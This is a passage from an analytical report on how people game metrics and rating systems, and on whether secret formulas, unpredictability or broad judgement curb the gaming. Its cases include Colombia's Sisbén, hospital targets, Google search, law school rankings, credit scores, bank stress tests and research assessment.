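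Fundación Karisma, the Colombian digital rights organisation for which Lopez wrote, asked the planning department which variables the new formula used and what studies supported them. The department refused to say, arguing that people could use the information to commit fraud and that disclosure might endanger the country's "macroeconomic and financial stability". Lopez objects that people cannot understand or contest their score, although it may decide whether they get housing, a pension supplement or help for their children. An estimate of what someone could earn may also misstate what they do earn. One source is a credit bureau whose owner accepts no liability for the quality of its data. Lopez wants everyone to have a right to an explanation of their score and to know which database led to any mark against them.

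CHRGJ's *Chosen by a Secret Algorithm* summarises similar objections raised at a New York University event on Colombia's pandemic payments. The government used Sisbén and other databases to choose 2.9 million recipients who had not applied, and paid them within weeks. Lopez told the audience that people saw the money as a lucky gift rather than a right. Neither the recipients nor the people who got nothing had any way to know the reason.

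The jump at 47 gives the government some reason to be cautious. But households misreported under Sisbén II without knowing the formula, and the planned defences against misreporting depend very little on secrecy. A worker who knew every weight would still find it hard to hide a salary that an employer had reported to the pension system. Informal work and possessions that appear in no database would be easier to hide.

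Colombia's Corte Constitucional has since held, in *Sentencia T-067/25* (2025), that public bodies in general should follow a principle of maximum disclosure for their automated systems, except where this would disproportionately harm other rights. It also criticised lower judges for accepting a refusal to disclose technical information without properly weighing the reasons. In August of that year, Fundación Karisma (2025) still described Sisbén's algorithm as confidential.

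### Replacing a familiar school test

The Colombian scholarship Ser Pilo Paga published its two criteria, a Sisbén cut-off and a minimum mark in the national school-leaving exam. In *Targeting Social Assistance*, Londoño-Vélez, Rodríguez and colleagues found that the share of exam takers below the Sisbén cut-offs rose from 53% in 2014, when the scholarship began, to 65% in 2019. The share had already risen from 45% in 2012, and they did not test for manipulation, so the scholarship may not have caused the increase. The change in exam results was clearer. In 2017, 2.3 times as many poor students reached a mark of 348 as the 2014 results had predicted. The government had to raise the minimum from 310 to 348 in three years to stay within its budget. Londoño-Vélez and colleagues attribute the higher marks to students working harder.

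Higher marks can also come from practice with one particular exam. Researchers can separate this from learning by giving pupils a second test of the same subject that has no consequences, so nobody prepares for it. Pupils who have learned more arithmetic should do better on both tests. The part of the gain that does not carry over to the second test is called score inflation.

Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991) used this method in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing on Achievement* to study a large American school district that had replaced one commercial test with another. The average mathematics score of its third-graders (aged about eight or nine) dropped by about half a school year when the new test came in, then climbed back to its old level over the next few years. The researchers then gave the old test to a sample of classes that had not prepared for it. These pupils scored about half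 a school year below the district's current average on the new test.

The return to the old test makes this convincing. If scores had dropped at first only because the new test was harder, pupils should have done better when they went back to the old one. They did worse, so teachers had evidently replaced their knowledge of the old test with knowledge of the new one. Changing tests gave the district a more accurate result in the first year, but the benefit had gone about four years later, so a district would have to change tests often to keep it.

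The same kind of inflation appeared statewide in Kentucky. *The Validity of Gains on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System* (Koretz and Barron, 1998) compared the state's own test, which brought schools rewards or sanctions, with a national survey test that did not affect them. Between 1992 and 1996, mathematics gains on the state test were roughly four times those on the national test. Pupils had made some real progress, but much less than the state's results suggested.

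Changing a test's questions does little to prevent gaming if the topics stay the same. Jennings and Bearak (2014), in *"Teaching to the Test" in the NCLB Era*, examined individual questions from state tests in New York, Massachusetts and Texas. Each state had a list of standards that pupils were supposed to meet, but its tests covered some of them year after year and regularly left others out. Pupils did better on questions about standards that had made up more of the test in earlier years. This is what one would expect if teachers had studied past papers, but it isn't proof of gaming, since teachers could have spent more time on those standards because they thought them more important. A designer who changes the questions therefore also has to vary which parts of the syllabus the test covers, which follows from Bentham's argument about examinations as well.

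### Waiting times in English hospitals

From about 2000 the government set limits on waiting times in English hospitals, published each hospital's results, and attached strong rewards and penalties to them, including putting managers' jobs at risk if they missed the limits. Bevan and Hood, who had proposed less predictable assessment in 2004, collected evidence of gaming in *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006). One target limited patients' time in an emergency department to four hours. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of meeting the limit. Others brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring their performance.

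A target for first appointments led an eye hospital in Bristol to cancel and delay follow-up visits, which did not count toward the target. By one estimate, at least 25 patients lost some of their sight as a result over two years. Ambulance services had to reach most life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and some services recorded many responses just under eight minutes and far fewer just over. Camacho and Conover found the same sign of gaming at a score of 47, and in both cases the people who recorded the figures had something to gain from them.

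The targets also brought real improvement. Scotland had a similar health service but did not adopt the English penalties, so it gives some idea of what would have happened without them. In *Did "Targets and Terror" Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (2008), Propper, Sutton and colleagues compared the shares of people on waiting lists who had waited more than 6, 9 and 12 months. After 2001 these shares fell in England relative to Scotland in both published and unpublished figures, though by different amounts. In *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (2010), they looked for the damage that Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts, and found no sign that hospitals had neglected less closely watched care or sent patients home in worse health.

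Hauck and Street (2007), in *Do Targets Matter?*, made a smaller comparison with Wales, which put less pressure on its managers. They followed three English hospitals and one Welsh hospital near the border, and the improvement was on the English side. One hospital is weak evidence about all of Wales, but the result agrees with the Scottish comparison.

These findings are compatible with Bevan and Hood's, because Propper and colleagues studied waits for planned treatment, while many of the worst examples of gaming came from emergency departments and ambulance services. A hospital can also treat more patients and still falsify the records of the last few who would make it miss a target. Health spending was rising quickly in England, but it was rising in Scotland too, so money alone is unlikely to explain the difference. However, England introduced other reforms that decade, including more choice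 of hospital for patients, which make the later years harder to interpret.

English regulators later tried some of the unpredictability that Bevan and Hood had wanted. In 2005–06 the Healthcare Commission, which had taken over assessing hospitals, replaced the star ratings with a system in which each organisation declared whether it met a set of standards. The Commission then inspected a sample of the organisations, some because their data looked suspicious and others at random. From 2007 it also made unannounced visits to check hygiene. Nobody appears to have tried unpredictable weights for the targets.

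Bloodstream infections with MRSA, a bacterium that resists many antibiotics, fell steeply in the years around the surprise hygiene visits. But the government had already told hospitals in 2004 to halve these infections, paid for extra cleaning and introduced a legal code on hygiene. All hospitals faced these measures at about the same time, so the fall can't show how much difference the visits made.

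## Records of rating systems that kept their formulas secret

Colombia kept its second poverty formula secret, but local staff learned to beat it by trying different answers. Search engines, credit bureaus and bank regulators have also kept formulas secret for years. The publisher of a law school ranking began to hide part of its method after schools exploited it. The records of these systems show what each designer hid, what participants worked out and how the designer reacted.

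These records can't show how much secrecy reduced gaming. Nobody has run Google with a published formula for comparison, and the most successful gaming goes undetected. For example, a shop that buys links to its website without getting caught looks like a popular shop in Google's data.

### Web search

In the late 1990s Google's founders published the idea behind their ranking. Their PageRank formula treats a link to a page as a vote, which counts for more if it comes from a page that has many votes itself. In *The PageRank Citation Ranking*, Page, Brin and colleagues (1999) saw that people might buy links on important sites but expected the price to keep this under control, which it didn't. From 2000 Google's browser toolbar also showed each page's PageRank from 0 to 10, and link sellers used the number to set their prices. Google stopped updating the public figure in 2013 and withdrew it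 in 2016. People kept selling links, relying instead on private companies' estimates of a site's importance.

Google keeps its current ranking formula secret, penalises sites that break its rules, and changes the formula constantly. It reported 4,725 changes to search in 2022, about 13 a day, so a trick found by experiment may soon stop working. Website owners can still learn what Google considers a good page, because since 2015 it has published its full guidelines, well over 100 pages long, for the people it pays to judge search results. Their judgements help Google decide whether to adopt a change but don't directly set the rank of any page.

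Keeping a formula secret does little to prevent gaming when everyone knows one of its main inputs, as with links in Google's search rankings. In the winter of 2010–11, the American department store J.C. Penney came first in Google's results for searches such as "dresses", "bedding" and "area rugs". Segal (2011) asked a specialist to find out why for *The Dirty Little Secrets of Search*, a New York Times investigation. The specialist found about 2,000 pages with links to the store, many on sites that had nothing to do with clothes or furniture. Penney said it had not authorised the links, and it dismissed its search consultants.

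Google had caught Penney's website breaking its rules three times before, but it missed this campaign until Segal presented his evidence. It then demoted the store by hand, and within two hours Penney fell from first place to 71st in a search for "Samsonite carry on luggage". By then the scheme had lasted through the Christmas shopping season. Around this time many retailers were asking Google to be more open about its formula, but Ederer and colleagues note that it became more secretive to prevent manipulation.

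In May 2024 the marketing specialist Rand Fishkin published an account of about 2,500 pages of internal documentation that Google had accidentally made public. The documents listed 14,014 attributes that Google's systems could record. One was called "siteAuthority", and others counted good and bad clicks on search results. Google's staff had for years denied or played down the use of such signals. Google confirmed that the documents were genuine but warned against drawing conclusions from outdated or incomplete information. The documents did not show how Google weighted the attributes or whether it used any given one in ranking.

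Specialists had already worked out some of what the leak revealed. In 2014 Fishkin asked his Twitter followers to search for a phrase and click on one result, which rose from seventh place to first within about three hours. A Google vice-president also testified in a 2023 antitrust trial that one ranking system used 13 months of data on clicks. The leak may have helped people who sell fake clicks, but Google introduced several changes against spam in the same months, so any later rise or fall in gaming would be hard to trace to the leak.

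The best independent measurement of search quality, *Is Google Getting Worse?* (Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2024), covers only product reviews. It tracked the results of 7,392 searches on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo for a year. Higher-ranked pages were more heavily optimised for search engines, had more links that earned a commission, and showed signs of poorer writing. Changes to the search engines reduced spam, but usually only briefly. Google's results improved somewhat over the year. The study shows that secrecy and frequent changes did not keep out gaming, but it had no search engine with a published formula for comparison. Product reviews also attract more gaming than most searches because they lead to sales.

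Google reported that its March 2024 changes reduced low-quality, unoriginal content in its results by 45%. Google defined such content and measured the reduction itself, so outsiders cannot check the figure.

Honest website owners bear much of the burden of this secrecy. HouseFresh, a small site that tests air purifiers, reported in 2024 that it had lost 91% of its traffic from Google. Its owners could only guess which Google change had caused the loss and how to respond. A 2019 European Union regulation required search engines to describe the main factors in their rankings, but exempted their algorithms and anything that would help people deceive consumers by manipulating results.

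In November 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation into one of Google's spam policies. Google had introduced the policy in 2024 to stop well-ranked sites from renting out space to outsiders who wanted their pages to rank higher. News publishers complained that Google was also demoting pages they had legitimately produced with commercial partners.

### Law school rankings

US News & World Report publishes the weights of its law school ranking, so American law schools know far more about what counts than website owners do. Besides the make-work jobs and smaller full-time classes already described, Ederer and colleagues mention that schools heavily advertised their professors' scholarship because the ranking relied partly on surveys of reputation. Schools also moved applicants with weak test scores into part-time programmes because the ranking counted only full-time students. US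 News closed this loophole in 2009 by counting part-time students too.

The next gap involved missing data. The ranking used the share of graduates employed at graduation and nine months later. If a school left out the first figure, US News estimated it by subtracting about 30 percentage points from the second. A school with 90% of its graduates employed after nine months but 50% at graduation gained by leaving the first figure blank, because US News would fill in about 60%. Dozens of schools did not report the at-graduation figure.

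In May 2010 US News announced that it would change the estimate it used when schools left the figure blank, and would not reveal the new one in advance. It described this as a move away from being "totally transparent about key methodology details". Schools could no longer calculate whether leaving the figure blank would help them, and those that did risked a harsh estimate. This use of secrecy was small and well aimed. The main weights remained public, and a school could avoid the uncertainty by reporting the true figure.

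Hiding an estimate could not stop schools from sending false figures. In 2011 the University of Illinois found that its law school had reported inflated test scores or grades for six of the previous ten entering classes. The American Bar Association, which accredits law schools, fined the school $250,000. Also in 2011, Villanova University's law school admitted reporting false admissions data. The universities' own investigations uncovered both cases, and other schools may have misreported undetected.

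The strongest challenge to the ranking concerned what it measured. In November 2022 the law schools of Yale and Harvard said they would stop sending data to US News, and dozens of others followed. Yale's dean objected that the ranking discouraged schools from supporting careers in public service. US News gave little credit for jobs that schools paid for, which made sense as a defence against make-work. But it also counted Yale graduates on school-funded fellowships at charities and public bodies much as if they were unemployed.

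US News changed the method and published the new weights with its 2023 ranking.

| What the ranking counted | Weight in 2013 | Weight in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation among academics, lawyers and judges | 40% | 25% |
| Test scores, grades and acceptance rate of entrants | 25% | 10% |
| Jobs and bar examination results | 20% | 58% |
| Faculty and library resources | 15% | 7% |

US News also began to use data that schools must report to the American Bar Association, so it could rank schools that refused to cooperate. Yale shared first place with Stanford that year. The new weights give schools less reason to court voters in the reputation surveys or chase applicants with high scores, and more reason to help their graduates find work and pass the bar exam. US News also restored full credit for many long-term fellowships funded by schools. This resolved Yale's complaint but again let other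 schools raise their employment figures by funding jobs, because a count of funded jobs does not show which are worthwhile.

### Credit scores in the United States and Germany

FICO, whose scores most American lenders use, publishes five groups of factors with approximate weights but keeps the formula within each group secret. Payment history makes up 35% of a typical score, the amounts a person owes 30%, the length of their credit history 15%, and new credit and the mix of credit types 10% each. American lenders who turn someone down must give the main reasons, so applicants also learn something from each refusal.

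People found a way to game the FICO credit score without knowing its formula. An American cardholder can add a relative as an "authorised user", and the card's history then appears on the relative's credit record. Companies began to sell places on strangers' cards to people with poor credit. In 2007 FICO announced that the next version of its score would ignore authorised users. This would also have lowered the scores of spouses and adult children who honestly shared a card. In 2008 FICO reversed this decision and said it had found another method, which it kept secret, to reduce the effect of rented accounts.

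SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, disclosed much less. It used about 250 criteria, according to IamExpat's *What are the new changes to Germany’s SCHUFA credit score system?*, and produced separate scores for different industries. SCHUFA showed businesses a different score from the basic one it gave consumers, according to BIIA, a trade association for business information companies. A person could check their score before applying for a loan and still not know what the bank would see.

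In 2018 the OpenSCHUFA project, run by the campaign groups Open Knowledge Foundation Deutschland and AlgorithmWatch, asked people to request their SCHUFA records and donate copies. Journalists at Der Spiegel and the broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk analysed the records of a few thousand volunteers. They found that some people had poor scores even though SCHUFA held no negative information about them, and that different versions of the score rated the same person differently. They did not recover the formula. Ghalme and colleagues cite OpenSCHUFA as an example of how secrecy leads people to try to learn the rule.

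The volunteers differed from the general population, and each supplied data on their finances from only one point in time. Unlike Colombia's local officials, they couldn't change one detail and look at the new score, which may be why SCHUFA was more successful at keeping its formula secret. But secrecy also made SCHUFA harder to hold to account, because a project looking for unfairness needed the formula as much as someone trying to cheat.

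The courts gradually weakened SCHUFA's position. In 2014 Germany's highest civil court ruled that the company had to tell people which of their data it used but could keep the formula as a trade secret. In 2023 the EU Court of Justice decided that a score is itself an automated decision if a company relies heavily on it to decide whether to offer a contract. Verbraucherzentrale Hamburg, a consumer advice centre, says people can therefore demand to know how SCHUFA arrived at their score.

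In a 2025 case against Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the same court considered what counts as an explanation. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles that had produced her result. A complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how different personal data would have changed the outcome might be. If a credit bureau claims that the details are trade secrets, it has to give them to a court or regulator, which then weighs the bureau's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation. That right doesn't necessarily require the bureau to publish its formula, though a series of good explanations would reveal much of it.

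In March 2026 SCHUFA introduced a new score that it calls the world's first completely transparent score for creditworthiness checks. It uses twelve published criteria, and consumers can calculate the result themselves (Fiedler 2026, *Neuer SCHUFA-Score*). Companies that use the score see the same number as the consumer. Several criteria, such as the age of a person's oldest bank account and how long they have lived at their current address, change only with time. These should be harder to game than a count of recent transactions, though they put young people and recent arrivals at a disadvantage.

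The change also helped people who compare credit offers. Under the old method, asking several banks for a credit card offer could lower a person's score, so consumers who didn't know the rule might have harmed their scores by following consumer advisers' recommendation to compare. PwC Legal explains that SCHUFA now counts all enquiries within 28 days as one, and treats an enquiry that leads to a contract as a single event.

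Openness has not ended the complaints. vzbv (2026), the federation of German consumer organisations, collected reports from people whose rating had dropped from "very good" or "excellent" to "good", "acceptable" or even "sufficient", although their finances and payment habits had not changed. People who complain do not represent all consumers, and a new formula will lower some scores even if it is more accurate. But the cases show that people can consider a score unjust even when they know how it works.

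Lenders are switching slowly. According to SCHUFA's *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score*, about 25% of the companies that had used its industry scores were using the new one, and SCHUFA expected about 50% of customers to do so by the end of 2026. Banks generally need their supervisor's approval to switch. For a while, some lenders will use the open score while others use secret ones. If borrowers learn to game the twelve criteria, the open score should become worse at predicting who fails to repay, while the old scores should change less. A fair comparison will take time because borrowers are still in the early months of learning, and lenders that switched first may have different customers from those that waited.

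### Stress tests for American banks

Every year the US Federal Reserve estimates how much the largest banks would lose in a severe recession. It writes a scenario, with figures such as unemployment and house prices, and feeds it into 21 models together with data from each bank. The models project each bank's capital, which absorbs losses, over nine quarters.

Since 2020, a bank's stress test result has affected how much capital it must hold. The "stress capital buffer" equals the fall from the bank's starting capital ratio to its lowest projected ratio, plus four quarters of planned dividends. If a bank starts at 12%, falls to 9% in the test and plans dividends worth 0.5%, its buffer is 3.5% of its risk-weighted assets. Banks would rather hold less capital, so they have a strong reason to do well in the test.

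The Fed told banks the stress-test scenario but hid most of the models. Until 2018 it described them only broadly, as Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020) recounts. From 2019 it added some equations and key variables, and showed how the models would treat some imaginary loan portfolios. Even Randal Quarles, the Fed vice-chair who had pushed for more openness, accepted in 2018 that banks might use such information to reduce their losses in the test without reducing their risks, according to Hintze (2026).

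A model might apply the same loss rate to two kinds of loan, even though one is riskier and pays more interest. A bank that knows this will prefer the riskier kind, because it earns more and needs no extra capital. If every bank does the same, they will all be exposed to the same mistake in the model.

Secrecy has a drawback even if no one leaks the models. Leitner and Williams argue in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2023) that banks may avoid worthwhile lending because they fear failing the test. For example, a bank might gain 3 from a type of loan but lose 10 if the hidden model treated that loan harshly. If the bank thinks the chance of this is 40%, the average loss is 4, which is more than the gain, so it doesn't lend. An easier test could reduce the chance to 20% and the average loss to 2, and the bank would then lend without having seen the model.

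The regulator can correct the lack of lending by making the test easier, without revealing anything, but an easier test also passes more banks with too little capital. Leitner and Williams show that some disclosure can still be best, for instance if banks are very willing to take risks or if a shortage of capital does little harm, which regulators of very large banks can rarely assume.

An earlier American stress test shows the danger of publishing a model and not updating it. The regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two huge mortgage companies, published its test in detail as a regulation. The test badly underestimated the losses that led the government to take over both companies in 2008. In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015) attribute this failure to a house price scenario that was too mild and to the regulator leaving the model and its parameters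 unchanged for as long as the rule was in force. The case is therefore better evidence against leaving a model unchanged than against publishing it, although having to publish and defend every change may discourage a regulator from making updates.

The Fed changed its policy more because of legal pressure than because of any new evidence about gaming. In December 2024 it promised to make its bank stress tests more open, citing recent changes in administrative law (Federal Reserve, *Due to evolving legal landscape & changes in the framework*, 2024). Banking groups sued the Fed the same month, arguing that the public should be able to comment on models that determine how much capital banks need. In October 2025 the Fed's board voted 6–1 to propose the changes (ABA Banking Journal, *Fed advances proposal to add transparency to large bank stress tests*, 2025).

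The Fed published the equations, variables and coefficients of its models with the proposal. Under the proposal, it would publish them every year and ask for comments on the scenario and on any important change to a model. A change would count as important if it moved any bank's lowest projected capital ratio by at least 0.2 percentage points, or the average by 0.1, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2025).

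The Federal Reserve's proposal, *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), lists the likely drawbacks of disclosure. Banks could more easily arrange their business to minimise the capital they need, and risks could build up wherever the models are lenient. Banks might also neglect their own risk models and copy the Fed's, which the proposal calls "model monoculture". Updating the models would take longer. The Fed judged that the benefits outweighed these drawbacks, expecting banks to plan better and possibly lend more, and outside experts to find mistakes in the models. It did not estimate how much gaming would increase.

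The proposal also included defences that don't rely on hiding the models. The Fed would examine banks' balance sheets as they stood on 30 September instead of 31 December, and publish the proposed scenario by 15 October, so banks would see the scenario only after the date used to measure their assets.

The Fed also tests banks with large trading businesses against a hypothetical sudden fall in markets, using their trading positions on a date it picks. It proposed to choose that date from a full year instead of a five-month period, to make it harder for banks to reduce risky positions just for the test. As with the rotating police checkpoints in Rajasthan, the rule is public but the time of the check is not.

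In February 2026 the Fed decided to keep banks' existing buffers until 2027, when it could calculate new ones with models that took account of public comments (Federal Reserve, 2026). Michael Barr, the board member who had opposed the plan, dissented. He argued in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* (Barr, 2026) that public comment would cause the tests to stagnate, and that this was already happening because the buffers were frozen at outdated levels.

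Capital at the largest banks then fell by less in the 2026 stress test than in any since 2020, according to Kyle Campbell's *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (June 2026). The smaller fall isn't evidence of gaming, because the scenario changes every year and the 2026 results did not affect how much capital banks had to hold.

The Federal Reserve (2026) finalised the changes on 30 September 2026. The vote was again 6–1 and the final rules closely followed the proposals, according to 鲍's article *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Banks with large trading businesses will face two hypothetical market shocks each year, and the one causing the larger loss will count. From 2028 the Fed will also average each bank's last two results, which should make its buffer steadier from year to year. Averaging halves the immediate gain from gaming a single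 test, but it does not reduce the gain for a bank that games the test every year.

Critics of the reform want the Fed to stop using the test results to set capital requirements. In September 2025, Barr suggested separating the two, as Bloomberg Law's *Fed’s Barr Offers Alternative Reforms to Big-Bank Stress Test* (2025) reports. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the campaign group Better Markets, wants supervisors to use the tests to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions instead. Banks would then gain less from gaming the models, whether or not the Fed published them, but the Fed would need another way to decide how much capital each bank must hold.

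## Surveys and trials of broad judgement in place of metrics

Some critics of the Federal Reserve's stress tests would set banks the broad goal of being sound and rely on supervisors' judgement instead of a formula. Lawyers describe a similar choice between rules and standards. A speed limit of 30 miles an hour is a rule, and a duty to drive with reasonable care is a standard. Drivers know in advance what the speed limit requires, but a court decides only afterwards what reasonable care required.

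### Rules and standards in tax and contracts

The American legal scholar David Weisbach argued in 1999 that tax law particularly needs standards. In most fields, a rule that gives sensible results in 99 cases out of 100 is good enough, because the odd case seldom comes up. In tax, advisers look for the odd case and sell it to their clients, so it becomes common. Legislators can respond by writing another rule for each scheme, which makes the law longer and opens new gaps, or by letting courts disregard any transaction that has no real purpose except to avoid tax.

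Scott and Triantis (2006), in *Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design*, apply the idea to business contracts. When the brewer Falstaff bought most of a rival's distribution network, it agreed to pay the seller 50 cents for each barrel sold over six years. The royalty made each extra barrel less profitable, so Falstaff had a reason to sell too few. The contract therefore also required Falstaff to use its "best efforts" to keep sales high, without defining the term. When the seller sued, the trial judge compared Falstaff's sales with those of two similar brewers, a test Falstaff could not have known beforehand.

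Scott and Triantis argue that such uncertainty can discourage false evidence as well as neglect. Suppose a seller can make a good widget for 8, and loses 10 if a court finds the widget defective. If the contract specifies only a weight, the seller can buy a crooked scale for 3 and skip the work. If it requires "merchantable" quality, the court might test weight, colour, strength or finish, each equally likely and each costing 3 to fake. Faking only the weight then costs 10.5 on average, because the seller still has a 75% chance of losing 10, and faking all four costs 12. Making a good widget is cheapest at 8, because it passes whichever test the court picks.

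Baseball clubs seem to reason the same way. The sport records almost everything a player does, yet clubs seldom pay players per home run, since a player might then try for one when the team needs something else. They more often pay a bonus for making the All-Star team, which depends on how other people judge the player's whole performance.

Vague terms make going to court more expensive, because each side has to argue for its preferred test and spend money predicting what the judge will accept. A seller who has done poor work can also propose a test that it happens to pass. Judges may apply the same standard differently. Choi (2019), in *The Substantive Canons of Tax Law*, describes American anti-abuse tests that weigh the facts of a taxpayer's case but ignore the statute being applied. Some judges considered the statute anyway, and the results were inconsistent.

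A standard can also become a rule. Once a court has measured "best efforts" against the sales of similar firms, later parties in the same jurisdiction know roughly what to aim for. Giving examples can also narrow a standard. One lease allowed the landlord to end it for "good cause" and listed causes such as unpaid rent and serious damage. An appeals court held that keeping a dog, though it broke the lease, was not good cause.

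Many contracts combine metrics with broad judgement. Eastern Air Lines and Gulf Oil tied the price of jet fuel to a published index of oil prices, but the index stopped following the market after government regulation in the 1970s. The court declined to choose a replacement. Scott and Triantis suggest that the parties could have added "any other appropriate index", which would have kept the convenience of a rule while the published index worked and let a court judge what should replace it if it failed.

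### How researchers raise their citation counts

Many universities have relied on counts of papers and citations to decide whom to hire and promote. The h-index, which the physicist Jorge Hirsch proposed in 2005, combines the two. A researcher has an h-index of 10 if 10 of their papers have at least 10 citations each and they do not have 11 papers with at least 11. Manheim thinks universities chose these measures largely because the data were available to anyone.

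Researchers can raise their h-index by citing their own papers that are just short of the citations needed. Suppose a researcher's seven papers have 12, 11, 9, 8, 7, 6 and 4 citations. Six of them have at least 6 citations, so the h-index is 6. To reach 7, the researcher needs one more citation to the sixth paper and three more to the seventh. Three new papers can supply all four. Total citations then rise by 7% and the h-index by 17%.

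In 2010 the French computer scientist Cyril Labbé gave an invented author, Ike Antkare, an h-index of 94 on Google Scholar by posting about 100 computer-generated papers that cited one another. Gaming by real researchers is harder to prove. A 2010 reform in Italy made citation measures part of the test for becoming a professor. Alberto Baccini and co-authors reported in 2019 that, after the reform, the share of citations to Italian research that came from within Italy rose faster than the equivalent share in comparable countries. More collaboration among Italians could also have raised this share, but the timing fits the reform.

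Metrics can also distort research even when nobody pads a citation list. Manheim points out that datasets and software are harder to cite than papers and so earn less credit than their importance deserves. A researcher who needs top-journal publications for tenure is better off keeping a dataset private and writing several papers from it than publishing it for others to use.

### What institutions promised and what they kept counting

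The San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA), from 2013, asks institutions not to judge individual researchers or papers by a journal's impact factor, the average number of citations to its recent articles. A European agreement from 2022 goes further by committing members of the Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment (CoARA) to base assessment mainly on qualitative judgement, with peer review at its centre, and to abandon inappropriate uses of the impact factor and the h-index.

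Some funders have replaced the list of publications with a narrative CV. An influential template, published by Britain's Royal Society in 2019, asks applicants to describe in prose what they have contributed to knowledge, other people's development, the research community and society. Applicants can no longer win by having a long list, but they benefit from writing well or hiring someone who does.

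China had some of the strongest rewards tied to publication metrics. A 2017 study of 100 Chinese universities found cash prizes of up to $165,000 for a single paper in a leading journal. In 2018 the government began a campaign against judging researchers by papers, job titles, degrees and awards alone. In 2020 two ministries told institutions to stop paying bonuses for papers and to have experts judge a few representative works.

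Surveys show that metrics remained common in universities after the early promises to move away from them. Erin McKiernan and co-authors collected 864 documents on promotion and tenure from 129 American and Canadian universities. In their 2019 report, 40% of the research-intensive universities mentioned the impact factor or something close to it, and most of those supported its use. The European University Association surveyed 260 universities the same year, and about three-quarters said they used the impact factor to assess researchers' publications. In a 2020 study of 92 biomedical faculties around the world, Danielle Rice and co-authors found that 95% listed peer-reviewed publications among their criteria for promotion, while only 1% listed data sharing.

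All three surveys predate the CoARA agreement. A written policy is also weak evidence of what a committee does, and removing a metric from it may change little if assessors still look the metric up. In a 2017 study of expert reports on candidates for posts at Swedish universities, Björn Hammarfelt and Alexander Rushforth found that assessors used impact factors and the h-index as convenient aids to their judgement. Applicants who expect this still have a reason to raise their scores on these metrics.

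Some people think assessors should use more data. The Scientist's *Using Data to Hire High-Impact Faculty* cites the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's view that statistical analysis does at least as well as intuitive judgements from casual interviews. The article counts the h-index among the useful data. Kahneman would keep interviews, but he advised interviewers to ask a few questions about each of six traits, which makes one strong impression less likely to decide the outcome.

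Unstructured judgement can also hide prejudice. Faculty search committees often say they want a candidate who is a good "fit". According to White-Lewis, who studied how committee members reach their decisions, the word implies a detailed scheme of evaluation, but racial biases can enter throughout the process. Rejected candidates have no way to check a judgement of poor fit as they could a publication count.

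### How far reviewers agree

A broad goal can guide behaviour only if assessors can recognise good work. In 2010, Lutz Bornmann and co-authors combined 48 studies of journal reviewing, covering 19,443 manuscripts. Agreement between reviewers' recommendations averaged 0.17, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

In a closer test for grants, published in 2018, Elizabeth Pier and co-authors had 43 experienced reviewers assess 25 real applications to the US National Institutes of Health in panels modelled on the agency's own. On average, two reviewers' ratings of the same application were no more alike than ratings of two different applications. But all 25 applications had eventually won funding, so reviewers were choosing among good proposals and might well have agreed about a bad one.

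In 2014, the AI conference NeurIPS tested the consistency of its acceptance decisions by sending 166 papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 26%. Each accepted a little over a fifth of the papers, so random choices at that rate would have produced disagreement on 35%. Each committee rejected more than half of the papers that the other accepted. Authors cannot easily game such a process, but it does not reliably reward better work.

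Some of the disagreement among reviewers is systematic. Jürgen Huber and co-authors (2022) sent reviewers the same finance paper, co-written by a Nobel laureate and a little-known colleague. Of the reviewers who saw only the laureate's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw only the colleague's. Kevin Boudreau and co-authors (2016) had 142 researchers rate 15 medical proposals and found that the more novel ones received lower scores. Applicants who know this can game the judges by adding a famous co-author or proposing something safer.

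Personal connections also affect reviewers' scores. In a 1997 study of 114 applications to Sweden's Medical Research Council, Christine Wennerås and Agnes Wold found that applicants connected to a committee member got better scores, even though that member did not score them. Women needed a much stronger publication record than men to get the same rating. Wennerås and Wold used publication and citation figures to show this, so metrics can help to check judges even where those metrics make poor targets.

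### Grants by lottery

When reviewers can recognise good proposals but cannot reliably rank them, a funder can randomise the decision itself by having reviewers set a threshold and drawing lots among the proposals that pass it. Applicants still have to convince the reviewers that their work is sound, but they gain nothing by polishing a proposal that is already safely above the threshold.

The Swiss National Science Foundation uses a lottery more sparingly, to separate applications close to the funding line. Its statistical model allows for some reviewers being stricter than others and estimates a range of plausible ranks for each application. If there is money for 50 grants, an application that probably ranks between 20th and 35th gets funded, while one that could rank anywhere from 42nd to 58th may go into the draw. Most applicants still win or lose on the reviewers' judgement, so this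 lottery gives people little new reason to apply.

The British Academy, which funds the humanities and social sciences, made a larger change in 2022. Its Fellows now decide only whether an application for a Small Research Grant, worth up to £10,000, is good enough, and a lottery chooses among those that pass. The Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that about 60% have passed in each round. In the 2025–26 round, the Academy made 244 awards from over 1,200 applications, a success rate of 19%. If 60% passed again, an application in the draw had about a 32% chance of an award.

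The British Academy reported in 2025 that its pool of applicants had grown by about 70%, with more than 1,100 applications in the latest round. In *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change...*, Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), the last of whom works for the Academy, compared the scheme with two of the Academy's fellowship programmes before and after the change. They estimate that the lottery brought in about 500 extra applicants a year. The comparison helps to rule out a general rise in demand for research money, though people may have had other reasons to prefer a small grant to a fellowship in those years.

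The mix of applicants changed as well.

| Share of the total | Before the lottery | After it began |
|---|---|---|
| Applications from Asian or Asian British researchers | 13% | 19% |
| Awards to Asian or Asian British researchers | 11% | 17% |
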